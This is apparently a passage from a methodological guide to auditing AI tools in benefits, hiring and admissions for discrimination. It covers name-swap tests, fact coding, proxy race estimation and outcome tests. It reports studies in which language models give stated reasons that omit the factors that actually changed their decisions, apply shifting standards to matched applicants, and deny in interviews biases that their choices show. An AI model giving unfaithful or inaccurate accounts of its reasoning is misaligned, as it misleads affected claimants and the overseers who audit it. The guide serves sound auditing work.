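Suppose changing a claimant's name from Emily to Lakisha raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points in half the files and lowers it by 20 points in the other half. The average gap is zero, so McNemar's test would probably not detect a difference. But in half the files, Lakisha has a worse chance than Emily with the same evidence. If the model is responding to race, this is disparate treatment of those individual claimants, even though other people with similar names benefit.

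A second possibility is that the model is so unstable in close cases that any small change can alter the result. Replacing the name Emily with Anne might then affect the decision as much as replacing it with Lakisha, and race would not be the reason for the change. A claimant would have a weaker discrimination case, but a benefits agency would still have a serious problem with arbitrary decisions.

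An auditor can test whether a tool responds to race by swapping names within racial groups as well as between them. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency care, included swaps such as Keisha to Aaliyah, both names associated with Black women. If swaps between groups change decisions more than swaps within them, the tool is probably responding to race or something the names suggest about race.

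Nghiem and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. Among the cases where a different name greatly changed the evaluative sentence, 72 to 88 percent also changed a lot when the researchers reran the same name, so most were already unstable. However, large changes were usually more common between names of different races than between names of the same race.

The researchers attribute that difference to the demographic contrast between the names. But they gave everyone in a racial group the same surname, so swaps within a race changed only the first name, while swaps between races changed both names. That larger change to the text could explain part of the difference. A better comparison would change both names in every swap.

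The usual test of direction cannot detect symmetric instability, but the total number of discordant pairs can help reveal it. In the Lakisha example, the share of discordant pairs exceeds the noise floor by 0.20², or 4 percentage points. Measuring such a small excess takes many files and repeated runs. In the meantime, an office can take the simpler step of rerunning each file under the real name and sending cases with inconsistent drafts for closer human review.

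An auditor should also check whether one group's results vary more than another's. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes an earlier method, JobFair, that measures the spread of scores as well as their average. If two groups both average 7 and the pass mark is 6, the group with the wider spread will usually have more people below the mark, so the instability would harm that group more.

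### Coding the facts in a pair of drafts

Counting the facts that matter to a case avoids many of the problems with sentiment scores. The following example uses the invented warehouse worker from the earlier sex swap, who is Laura Hughes in one version of the file and Mark Hughes in the other. The tool recommends denial in both cases and writes these summaries:

- **Mark:** "Mr Hughes resigned after his manager moved him to night shifts. His partner also works nights, and he could not leave his six-year-old son alone. He asked twice for day shifts."
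- **Laura:** "Ms Hughes resigned after a change to her shifts. She says that she had difficulty arranging care for her son. She had raised concerns about her hours."

Before running the tool, an experienced referee lists the facts in the file relevant to whether the claimant had good cause to quit. The auditor then replaces names, titles and pronouns in the drafts with neutral terms and shuffles the drafts. Two people independently give each fact 2 points if the draft states it fully, 1 if the wording is vague or weaker, and 0 if it is missing.

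| Fact in the file | Mark's draft | Laura's draft |
|---|---|---|
| The manager moved the claimant to night shifts | 2 | 1 ("a change to her shifts") |
| The claimant could not leave a six-year-old alone | 2 | 1 ("difficulty arranging care") |
| The claimant's partner also works nights | 2 | 0 |
| The claimant asked twice for day shifts | 2 | 1 ("raised concerns about her hours") |

The drafts differ in inclusion, because Mark's includes all four facts and Laura's includes three. They also differ in language, because Mark's scores 6 out of 6 on the three facts they share and Laura's scores 3. The coders should also record phrases that cast doubt on the claimant. Both versions of the file contain the same testimony, but only Laura's draft introduces it with "she says".

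The coding sheet also needs a field for statements that are not in the file. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) scored summaries separately for what they retained, omitted and invented. Omissions may well be more common than inventions. In a study of clinical notes described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45 percent and a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent.

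One pair of drafts is weak evidence of disparate treatment. Suppose the auditor runs each version ten times, and the partner's night work appears in nine of Mark's drafts and five of Laura's. A difference at least this large would still occur about 14 percent of the time if both versions were equally likely to mention it.

The auditor therefore repeats the process with many files. For each file, the auditor calculates the average share of relevant facts included in the male drafts and in the female drafts, subtracts one from the other, and then averages the differences across all the files. To see how much of the resulting difference is noise, the auditor splits the reruns of the same version into two batches and compares them in the same way. If male and female drafts differ by 6 percentage points, but batches of the same version usually differ by only 1, the claimant's sex is probably affecting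 what the tool includes.

A total score can hide how a draft handles the fact that decides a case. If the law asks whether the claimant tried to keep the job, the two requests for day shifts may matter more than everything else on the list. The auditor should choose such facts before seeing any drafts and report the results for them separately.

Fact coding does not show whether the differences it finds would change a decision. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* reports differences in wording but acknowledges that it could not tell whether they would affect who got a place in surgical training.

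To test this, the auditor can ask experienced caseworkers to approve or deny each claim using the neutral drafts, without the tool's recommendation. Each caseworker should see only one version of any file. Because the caseworkers do not know the claimant's sex, a consistent gap in approval rates between the male and female versions would have to come from how the tool described the case.

Having caseworkers make decisions from the drafts takes a lot of staff time. If 30 caseworkers read 40 drafts each, they make 1,200 decisions, enough for 600 matched pairs. If the two decisions differ in 20 percent of pairs, the audit could reliably detect a gap of about 5 percentage points, but not a much smaller one. Caseworkers also disagree with each other, which may raise that percentage, so the auditor should have several of them read some of the same drafts to measure how often they disagree.

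## Checking whether the reasons given are the reasons used

Drafts usually include reasons for their recommendations. For example, the stated reason for a denial might be that the claimant resigned without first trying to keep the job. Claimants and officials read this as the cause of the denial, but the claimant's name could have changed the result without appearing in the reasons.

Stated reasoning is faithful if it names the factors that changed the decision. An auditor cannot tell this from reading alone, so they have to change something in the file, see whether the decision changes, and then check whether the reasons mention what they changed.

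### The reasoning, the summary and the letter

Many current models write out their working, often called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can influence the decision because the model continues from it when writing the answer. But the model produces each word through internal numerical calculations, most of which never appear as text.

Some AI companies hide the full trace from customers and show them a summary, which a second model may write. The summary can leave out a step that mattered, and an auditor who has only the summary cannot tell whether it did.

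The purpose of the decision letter is to justify the result to the claimant. If the tool writes the letter after settling on a recommendation, the reasons in the letter cannot have influenced the decision. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that models that answered a question wrongly before explaining their answer tended to give incorrect reasoning, even when they could reason correctly if they explained first.

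An auditor should save these texts separately and note which one each check used.

### Evidence from planted hints

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to test questions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

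In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, so an office cannot assume that one model's reasoning is as informative as another's. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. An auditor who read only the letters could therefore miss influences acknowledged in the traces.

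These rates are approximate. When Young classified the same responses with three different methods, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points.

A hint's influence can also be detectable before the model writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations. Before a model wrote any reasoning, the classifiers predicted whether it would use a hint, with about the same accuracy as another language model that had read the whole reasoning trace.

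Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint does not make reasoning unfaithful. A short explanation cannot include everything that influenced an answer, so it may be accurate but incomplete. They tested this on small models whose reasoning had omitted an influential hint. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed up to 60 percent of one model's answers, which shows that the reasoning had contributed to those answers.

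Researchers also generated many responses to the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares.

This is a good reason not to treat every omission as deception, and to read several runs of an important file. But the claimant receives only one letter. If religion changed the decision, a letter that discusses only income is inadequate, even if income also mattered and another run mentioned religion.

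Reading the model's reasoning more closely does not solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step in a model's reasoning on maths problems changed its chance of reaching its final answer, by restarting the model 50 times from each point in the text. In one solution, the model suggested in two similar-looking steps that it might have made an error. The first step did not affect the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. These were small models solving maths problems, so the result may not apply fully to casework, but it is a warning against assuming that the most prominent reason in a draft mattered most.

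### Searching for factors missing from the reasons

An unverbalized bias is a factor that shifts decisions systematically but is not cited in the model's stated reasoning. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built software to search for such factors without a list of suspects prepared in advance. It works in five steps:

1. **Propose factors.** The software groups similar files together, and a language model reads 30 of them, three from each of ten groups. It suggests details that might affect a decision, such as an applicant's sex or the tone of their writing. It does not see the decisions of the model under test.
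2. **Write matched pairs.** Another model writes two versions of each file, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third model checks a sample and removes factors whose versions differ in other important ways.
3. **Remove openly cited factors.** The model under test decides the original files. If its reasoning cites a factor as grounds for the decision in more than 30 percent of them, the software drops that factor.
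4. **Test the decisions.** The model under test decides both versions of each file. The software applies McNemar's test to the discordant pairs, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of factors. It starts with about 200 files and adds more in stages, dropping factors that have almost no chance of reaching significance.
5. **Check the reasons.** For each factor, another model reads the reasoning in the discordant pairs. The software reports the factor only if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30 percent of them.

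The last step uses only discordant pairs because those are the cases where the factor may have changed the decision:

citation rate = discordant pairs whose reasoning cites the factor ÷ all discordant pairs

Suppose an auditor tests 90 factors on 2,000 pairs each. For one factor, the model favours the first version in 90 pairs and the second in 40, a gap of (90 − 40) ÷ 2,000, or 2.5 percentage points. McNemar's statistic is 50² ÷ 130, or 19.2, well above the threshold of about 11.9 after correcting for 90 factors. If the model's reasoning cites the factor in 18 of the 130 discordant pairs (14 percent), the method classifies the factor as an unverbalized bias. If the reasoning cites it in 45 pairs (35 percent), the method drops the factor, although the effect on applicants is the same.

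### What the search found in seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. The hiring test used real CVs, while the loan and university applications were synthetic. The table shows the unverbalized biases they found.

| Task | Favoured applicants | Models affected | Gap in percentage points |
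|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | People with names or other details associated with Black Americans | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
| Loans | People with better written English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
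| Loans | People who wrote formally | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

All the gaps by sex favoured women, and all the gaps by race favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for other biases, but they did not test this. The hiring results come from the same CVs that Karvonen and Marks used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

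About a third of the reported biases have a 95 percent confidence interval that includes zero, even though they passed the significance test. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method normally used for two unrelated groups, which ignores the matching and makes the intervals wider.

An audit that changed only names could easily miss the biases involving language. These biases are not necessarily unlawful, but marking down a loan applicant for grammatical errors could disadvantage people of some national origins.

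### The loan application that changed by one sentence

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application from a fictional Miguel Garcia and approved another that differed only in a sentence about his religious affiliation.

The applicant's debt-to-income ratio, the share of his income that goes towards debt payments, was the same in both responses. Claude's reasoning treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but as less important than his creditworthiness in the approval. Neither response cited religion. A loan officer who saw only one of them would find an ordinary financial judgment and no sign of discrimination.

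This pair alone proves little, because the researchers ran each version only once, at a setting that allows some randomness. The evidence of bias is that Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across all 2,500 applications. If religion had no effect, a result this uneven would occur by chance about once in a million tests. Claude's reasoning cited religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed, so "unverbalized" here means that the reasoning seldom cited it.

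### Limits of the method

The 30 percent threshold is arbitrary, but a threshold of 20 or 40 percent would have changed the status of only about 5 or 6 percent of factors at the first filter, because most were either rarely cited or cited more than half the time.

A more serious problem is that the method leaves out biases that the model states in its reasoning. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested English proficiency in hiring, it changed one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, far more than any bias in the table. The model mentioned proficiency in its reasoning 79 percent of the time, so the method did not count it as an unverbalized bias. Grok had no reported biases in university admissions, partly because its reasoning often discussed applicants' backgrounds. It described one applicant as "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and counted this in her favour. An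 office would be badly mistaken to conclude from the empty result that Grok was unbiased.

It is also unclear what should count as citing a factor. In loan cases, Grok's responses sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and then called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The formal definition counts this as a citation, but the researchers also describe such cases as filter errors. A discrimination audit should still test for the effect of race when a response includes a denial that race mattered.

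Using models to write the variants causes other errors. The quality check removed 42 percent of the proposed factors, including 65 percent of those for hiring. In one proposed test of age bias, the "older" CVs also had much more work experience, so the researchers could not use the test. A factor missing from the final list may have failed this check, so an auditor should list the untested factors in the report. Some odd variants remained, such as one in which Miguel Garcia was Hindu, an unusual combination with a Hispanic name.

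The model that checked for citations agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 examples. It tended to find citations that the readers did not, which would cause the method to miss some biases. In a separate check, the researchers instructed a model to apply 40 hidden biases. The method found 34 of them, and the citation checker caused all six misses.

An office can use the same approach with its own list of factors instead of the model's suggestions. The list should include at least every protected trait that appears in the office's files, whether or not a model suggests it.

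### When the same fact counts for one person and against another

The Garcia applications show shifting standards, where the model treats the same fact differently in two matched files. Arcuschin and colleagues give another example from the same model. Andre Thompson, a fictional 55-year-old janitor, reported an annual income of $156,564 and applied for a motorcycle loan. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude wrote in its reasoning that this income was "exceptionally high for a janitor" and raised the possibility of fraud. When the application described him as African American, Claude wrote that the income was "a strong income level" and approved the loan.

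Either reaction might be defensible by itself. A lender may reasonably question such an income, but it should question it for both applicants.

In a university admissions example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected Christopher Taylor on the grounds that an SAT score of 1130 was "typically not competitive". It admitted Christina Taylor with the same record, and its reasoning suggested the score might not fully reflect her ability.

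Examples like these are easy to find after the fact, because the reasons in a discordant pair have to support opposite results. Reasons can differ in the same way when a model approves a file on one run and rejects the same file on another. To show that a trait affects the standard, the auditor should choose the facts to compare in advance and examine all the pairs, including those where the decisions match.

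Suppose reviewers code how drafts treat an unusually high income in 200 files, with several runs of each version, and find that drafts treat it as a warning sign 18 percent of the time for white applicants and 9 percent for Black applicants. If this rate usually differs by only 1 or 2 points between batches of runs under the same description, race is probably affecting how the tool judges income. The reviewers should see only the passage about income, without the names or the final decision.

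### Shortcuts that mislead

The simplest way to audit reasons is to search them for words such as "Black", "woman" or "Muslim". Karvonen and Marks tried this on reasoning from three commercial models in conditions where the models' hiring decisions were biased. Neither their keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or sex. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning, produced in its built-in reasoning mode, for 63 CVs where changing the name changed its decision. They found no mention of race or sex there either.

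A keyword search can also flag a fair draft. If a claimant resigned because of racial harassment, the draft has to discuss race to decide whether she had good cause. A draft may need to mention a disability to explain why someone needs more hours of care. If an office penalises every mention of a protected trait, its tool may start leaving out facts that help claimants. A search for protected terms would also miss a draft that used a proxy, such as a career break.

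Asking a model whether race or sex affected its decisions is not a reliable check. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) showed 10,000 pairs of invented immigrants to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked which person in each pair to admit. In a separate interview, GPT-3.5 answered that "gender should not influence immigration decisions". Yet Mao and Zhao estimate that both models would favor a woman over an otherwise equal man, with GPT-3.5 choosing the man about 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 about 37 percent.

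The interviews could also suggest bias that the decisions did not show. GPT-4 said that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks, but its choices showed no penalty for those countries. It was somewhat more likely to admit people from Iraq and Sudan than from India, the comparison country. These models are old, and newer ones may answer differently. But a model asked about its past decisions still generates new text in reply, so an auditor needs to compare that text with the decisions.

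A third shortcut is to have software score the reasoning for fairness. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, compared bias in the reasoning and answers of five small models on questions about stereotypes. The correlation was below 0.6 for every model and type of bias, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some biased answers followed reasoning that seemed fair, and the reverse also happened.

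The true relationship may be stronger than this, because Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes, and used another language model to label which reasoning was biased. They also used that model's labels to test scoring methods. The best method, a model judge, had an average F1 of 0.84, which measures agreement with those labels, not with human judgments.

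The study also gives an example of how a simple score can mark fair text as biased. When asked about drug dealing, a model might correctly reason that "the context does not state that a Hindu is the one selling drugs". A method that looks for sensitive words may flag this because it contains "Hindu", though the sentence rejects the stereotype.

The janitor's case shows the opposite error. Neither passage about his income mentions race or uses a stereotype, so each could get a perfect fairness score. A reader can see the unfairness only by comparing the two.

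### What an auditor can check in the reasons

Stated reasons have to be correct even when they do not reveal the cause of a decision. An auditor can check that the cited rule exists, that the cited facts are in the file, and that the draft applies the same standard to both versions of a matched pair. The auditor can also test whether a stated reason matters by changing the fact it relies on. If a draft gives a missing document as the reason for denying a claim, adding the document should make approval more likely.

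The following example returns to the matched files of Mark and Laura Hughes, the invented warehouse worker. Suppose that Rule 14 of the office's manual requires claimants to make reasonable efforts to keep their jobs before they resign. The tool writes these reasons:

- **Mark, approved:** "Rule 14 requires reasonable efforts to keep the job. Mr Hughes asked twice for day shifts, which was a reasonable effort."
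- **Laura, denied:** "Rule 14 requires a written request before resigning. Ms Hughes asked only twice for day shifts, and relatives could have looked after her son."

The auditor reruns each version 20 times to see how often the tool approves it, and then another 20 times with the main stated reason changed.

| Check | Mark's draft | Laura's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited rule exist, and was it in force at the time? | Yes | Yes |
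| Does the draft describe the rule correctly? | Yes | No. Rule 14 does not require a written request. |
| Are the cited facts in the file? | Yes | No. The file does not mention any relatives. |
| Does the draft leave out a fact that could change the result? | It leaves out the partner's night shifts, but this does not hurt him. | Yes. It leaves out the partner's night shifts, which limited her childcare options. |
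| How does the draft judge the two requests for day shifts? | As enough | As too few |
| Does changing the main stated reason affect the result? | Yes. Without the two requests, approvals fall from 15 to 6 of 20. | Barely. With a written request added, approvals rise from 4 to 5 of 20. |
| Does the draft cite the claimant's sex? | No | No |

The auditor should check the rules a draft cites against the official source, not the tool's own database, which may be out of date. Software can confirm that a rule number or quotation exists, but someone who knows the law should decide whether the draft describes the rule correctly and whether the rule applies. This check is important for tools like Nevada's, which sometimes cited the wrong state law in testing.

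The last row is for information only, because citing the claimant's sex is neither a pass nor a fail. In this example, changing the file from Laura to Mark raises approvals from 4 to 15 of 20, while adding the written request has almost no effect. This is good evidence that Laura's draft does not give the real cause of her denial. Mark's result depends on his two requests, but sex could also affect it.

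If Laura were a real claimant, the invented requirement and the unsupported claim about relatives would be enough to reject the draft, whatever caused them. To find out whether such errors are more common in drafts about women, the auditor applies the checklist to many pairs and compares the error rates for women and men. A single combined error rate would hide differences in the kind of error. For example, the tool might overstate the rules for women but omit evidence for men.

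A draft can pass every check and still be biased. In a close case, the law and the evidence may support either result, so the tool could approve Mark and deny Laura with accurate citations and sensible arguments in both letters. The auditor therefore has to report the gap in decisions even when the reasons are sound.

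## Auditing decisions in real cases

An outcome-based audit uses the decisions that real people received, so it can detect differences that matched pairs miss, including those that come from the case files.

Some of these differences come from proxies. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues at the hiring software company Eightfold removed names, locations and other personal details from about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, then had nine language models score them. They counted a score at or above the model's median as a selection. Each model's lowest impact ratio by race was between 0.64 and 0.81. GPT-4o, for example, selected 76.6 percent of Asian candidates, 68.5 percent of white candidates and 65.9 percent of Black candidates. A name-swap test of the same system would not have detected these differences,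 because the names were removed before scoring.

These ratios don't prove that the models judged anyone unfairly, since the groups may have differed in relevant experience. Eightfold was also comparing the models with its own product, whose lowest ratio was 0.957.

Records can also be less complete for some people than for others. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) points out that when an employer wrongly classifies a worker as an independent contractor, the worker's wages are missing from the state's records. Both versions of a matched pair would lack those wages, so the comparison would show no difference. But if employers misclassify one group more often, that group will receive more wrongful refusals.

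The people who apply are not a random sample of those who are eligible. Kuka and Stuart found in *Racial Inequality in Unemployment Insurance Receipt and Takeup* that Black workers who leave a job are 24 percent less likely than white workers to receive unemployment insurance, mainly because a smaller share of those who are probably eligible take up the benefit. An audit that starts with applications will miss this gap. It may also compare groups whose cases differ in strength, if people in one group apply only when they are almost certain to win.

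### Keeping the draft as well as the decision

For each case, the office should save the file as the model received it, the model version and instructions, the draft, the signed decision and any appeal result. It should also record which office handled the case, the date and the type of claim. The log should include cases that staff handled without the tool, because staff may use it more often for some kinds of claimants.

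Suppose drafts recommend approval for 60 percent of men and 52 percent of women, and referees then approve 60 percent of men and 58 percent of women. An office that kept only the signed decisions would see a gap of 2 percentage points and might think the tool was nearly neutral. If it also kept the drafts, it would see that the tool's gap was 8 points and that referees removed most of it.

### How averages hide a gap

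An auditor should compare groups within the same post, office or type of claim before adding the results together. In this example, 100 people from each group apply for each of two posts.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.6 |
| Post 2 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Both posts | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 1.0 |

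The combined figures show perfect parity, although each post has a gap of 20 percentage points. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

This happened on a large scale in the data used in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The data came from the assessment vendor pymetrics and cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor used a classifier, not a language model. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and the classifier compared their play with that of the employer's current staff to label each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend".

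Across all positions, the algorithm recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They flagged a position if a group failed the four-fifths test there and the difference was statistically significant. After correcting for the number of positions tested, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions (10.6 percent) and on Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.3 percent). The flagged positions received 25.9 percent of all applications from Black people and 14.7 percent of those from Asian people. If the algorithm had recommended these applicants at the rate of the most favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people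 and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

The true numbers may be higher because about 60 percent of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported it. However, the researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability and did not know how employers used each recommendation. The results are therefore evidence of unequal outcomes but do not establish that the algorithm treated equally qualified people differently.

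Averaging across posts can also create a gap between groups that does not exist within any post. Suppose one post selects 60 percent of applicants from every group and another selects 20 percent. If 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B apply for the first post, and the rest apply for the second, the combined selection rates are 52 percent for group A and 28 percent for group B. An auditor who saw only those rates could wrongly conclude that the tool favours group A.

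In a benefits office, the equivalent of a post is a type of claim. People who quit, people who were fired and people who earned too little to qualify face different legal tests, so each type needs its own comparison. Dividing the cases too finely leaves too few in each comparison to detect a difference, so the auditor should choose the categories before seeing the results.

The pymetrics data also showed a problem that no single employer could have found. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent received a "do not recommend" label for all ten, more than expected if the decisions had been independent. When Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on the callbacks from Kline and colleagues' field experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to the share expected by chance. If many benefits offices used the same model, an error about a particular kind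 of claimant could likewise affect the same person's claims in several programmes.

### When nobody recorded the claimant's group

The best source of group data is usually the claimants, who can fill in a voluntary form that caseworkers and the model never see. But many people leave such forms blank, and whether they respond may depend on the decision in their case, especially if the office asks after announcing it.

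Without self-reported data, US auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which calculates:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ the sum of the same product for all groups

Suppose half of the people with a claimant's surname are Black and half are white. The claimant lives in an area that is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that the claimant is Black is (0.5 × 4) ÷ (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80 percent. The method assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. This is often false, for example when relatives live near one another.

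Even random errors in labelling race make a gap look smaller. Suppose a tool approves 70 percent of white claimants and 50 percent of Black claimants. Suppose also that 20 percent of the people the auditor labels Black are white, 10 percent of those labelled white are Black, and the other labels are correct. The auditor would then find approval rates of 68 percent for people labelled white and 54 percent for people labelled Black, a gap of 14 points instead of 20.

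approval rate for people labelled Black = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54 percent

approval rate for people labelled white = 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68 percent

The measured gap is 14 percentage points, but the real gap is 20. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that the same mixing occurs in regression analysis, even when the labels are accurate overall.

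Real labelling errors are not random, so they can also make a gap look larger. BISG is more likely to label Black people correctly if they live in mostly Black areas. If those areas are poorer and poverty affects the decision, the people labelled Black will have worse results than Black claimants as a whole. Xin and colleagues describe mortgage studies in which BISG overstated racial gaps, and other lending studies in which estimated race understated them.

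*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found that the estimated gap is sensitive to the cut-off, the probability above which the auditor assigns someone to a group. An auditor should therefore report results for several cut-offs, or use the probabilities directly.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) presents a correction that reduced the error by up to 84 percent in a test on North Carolina voters' party registration. It assumes that surnames have no separate effect on the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. This assumption may be reasonable for party registration, but it is a poor one for a drafting tool that might respond to the surname itself. An auditor could test it by swapping surnames associated with the same race.

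A more cautious approach is to report the full range of gaps in approval rates that fit the data. Suppose an area has 50 Black and 50 white claimants, and the tool approves 60 of the 100. If the auditor doesn't know each claimant's race, the approval rate for Black claimants could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. Surnames may narrow that range, but *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxy information generally cannot reduce it to a single value.

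### Control variables that hide discrimination

Auditors often use regression to compare people whose cases have similar recorded facts. If the regression leaves out a relevant fact, such as whether a claim missed a legal deadline, a fair tool can look biased when one group has more late claims. This is called omitted-variable bias. The opposite mistake, included-variable bias, is to control for something that is itself part of the discrimination.

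Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have equally strong cases. The tool describes 70 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women as credible. It then approves 80 percent of the claimants it describes as credible and 20 percent of the others, whatever their sex.

approval rate for men = 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 percent

approval rate for women = 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 percent

The credibility findings caused the entire gap of 12 percentage points, but the gap disappears if the auditor controls for them, because men and women with the same finding have the same approval rate.

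Controlling for a rule or a place can hide a racial disparity. *Racial Inequality in the U.S. Unemployment Insurance System* (Skandalis, Marinescu and Massenkoff, 2022) found that Black claimants were entitled to 18.3 percent less unemployment insurance than white claimants. After accounting for work history, differences between state rules alone produced a gap of 8.4 percent. States with larger Black populations tended to have stricter rules, according to the paper. Controlling for the state would remove this part of the gap from the results. That makes sense if the question is whether officials apply their own state's law equally, but not if it is whether the national system disadvantages Black workers.

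The table gives some common choices for a benefits audit.

| Control variable | When it helps | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Past earnings, checked against payslips | The law sets a minimum | Little, if the payslips are complete |
| Past earnings, from state records alone | The records are equally accurate for all groups | Wages missing more often for one group |
| Number of documents in the file | Claimants chose what to send | Staff or the tool asking one group for more proof |
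| Office | Offices handle different kinds of claim | A stricter office serving mostly one group |
| Postcode | Local conditions affect the legal test | The tool using the area as a proxy for race |
| The tool's findings or summary | The auditor wants to study only the final step | Discrimination in the findings or summary |

Whenever possible, the auditor should use legally relevant facts taken from the original evidence, not from the tool's output. It also helps to report the gap before adding any controls and again after each one. If adding postcode makes the gap disappear, the office should find out why postcode affects its decisions.

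### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which examines how the selected cases turn out and so avoids having to list every relevant fact. If a bank's Black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe Black applicants. Similarly, if the women an employer hires do better than the men, the employer may have held the women to a higher standard.

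The test can be wrong even with perfect data. For example, an employer might approve every applicant with at least a 50 percent chance of completing the probation period, regardless of group. Half of group A might have a 90 percent chance and the other half a 55 percent chance, while half of group B have a 60 percent chance and the other half a 55 percent chance.

success rate in group A = (90 + 55) ÷ 2 = 72.5 percent

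success rate in group B = (60 + 55) ÷ 2 = 57.5 percent

Both groups faced the same threshold, but the outcome test suggests that the employer held group A to a higher standard. The test compares averages, while discrimination affects people close to the threshold. Group A's average is higher only because the group includes some applicants who were never in doubt. This is called the problem of inframarginality.

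Now suppose the employer does discriminate and requires applicants from group B to have at least a 58 percent chance of success. It rejects everyone in that group with a 55 percent chance, and those it accepts succeed 60 percent of the time. Group A's success rate is still 72.5 percent, so the outcome test again points to discrimination against group A, even though the employer is discriminating against group B.

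### Threshold tests and their assumptions

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) introduced the threshold test to address this problem by estimating the thresholds themselves. The paper applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest police departments. The decision was whether to search a driver, and a search counted as successful if it found contraband.

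The test assumes that an officer estimates each driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches everyone above a threshold, which can differ by race and department. It also assumes that the chances among drivers of each race in each department follow a beta distribution, a curve that can be bell-like or skewed. A computer then looks for the curves and thresholds that best explain how often officers searched drivers and how often they found contraband.

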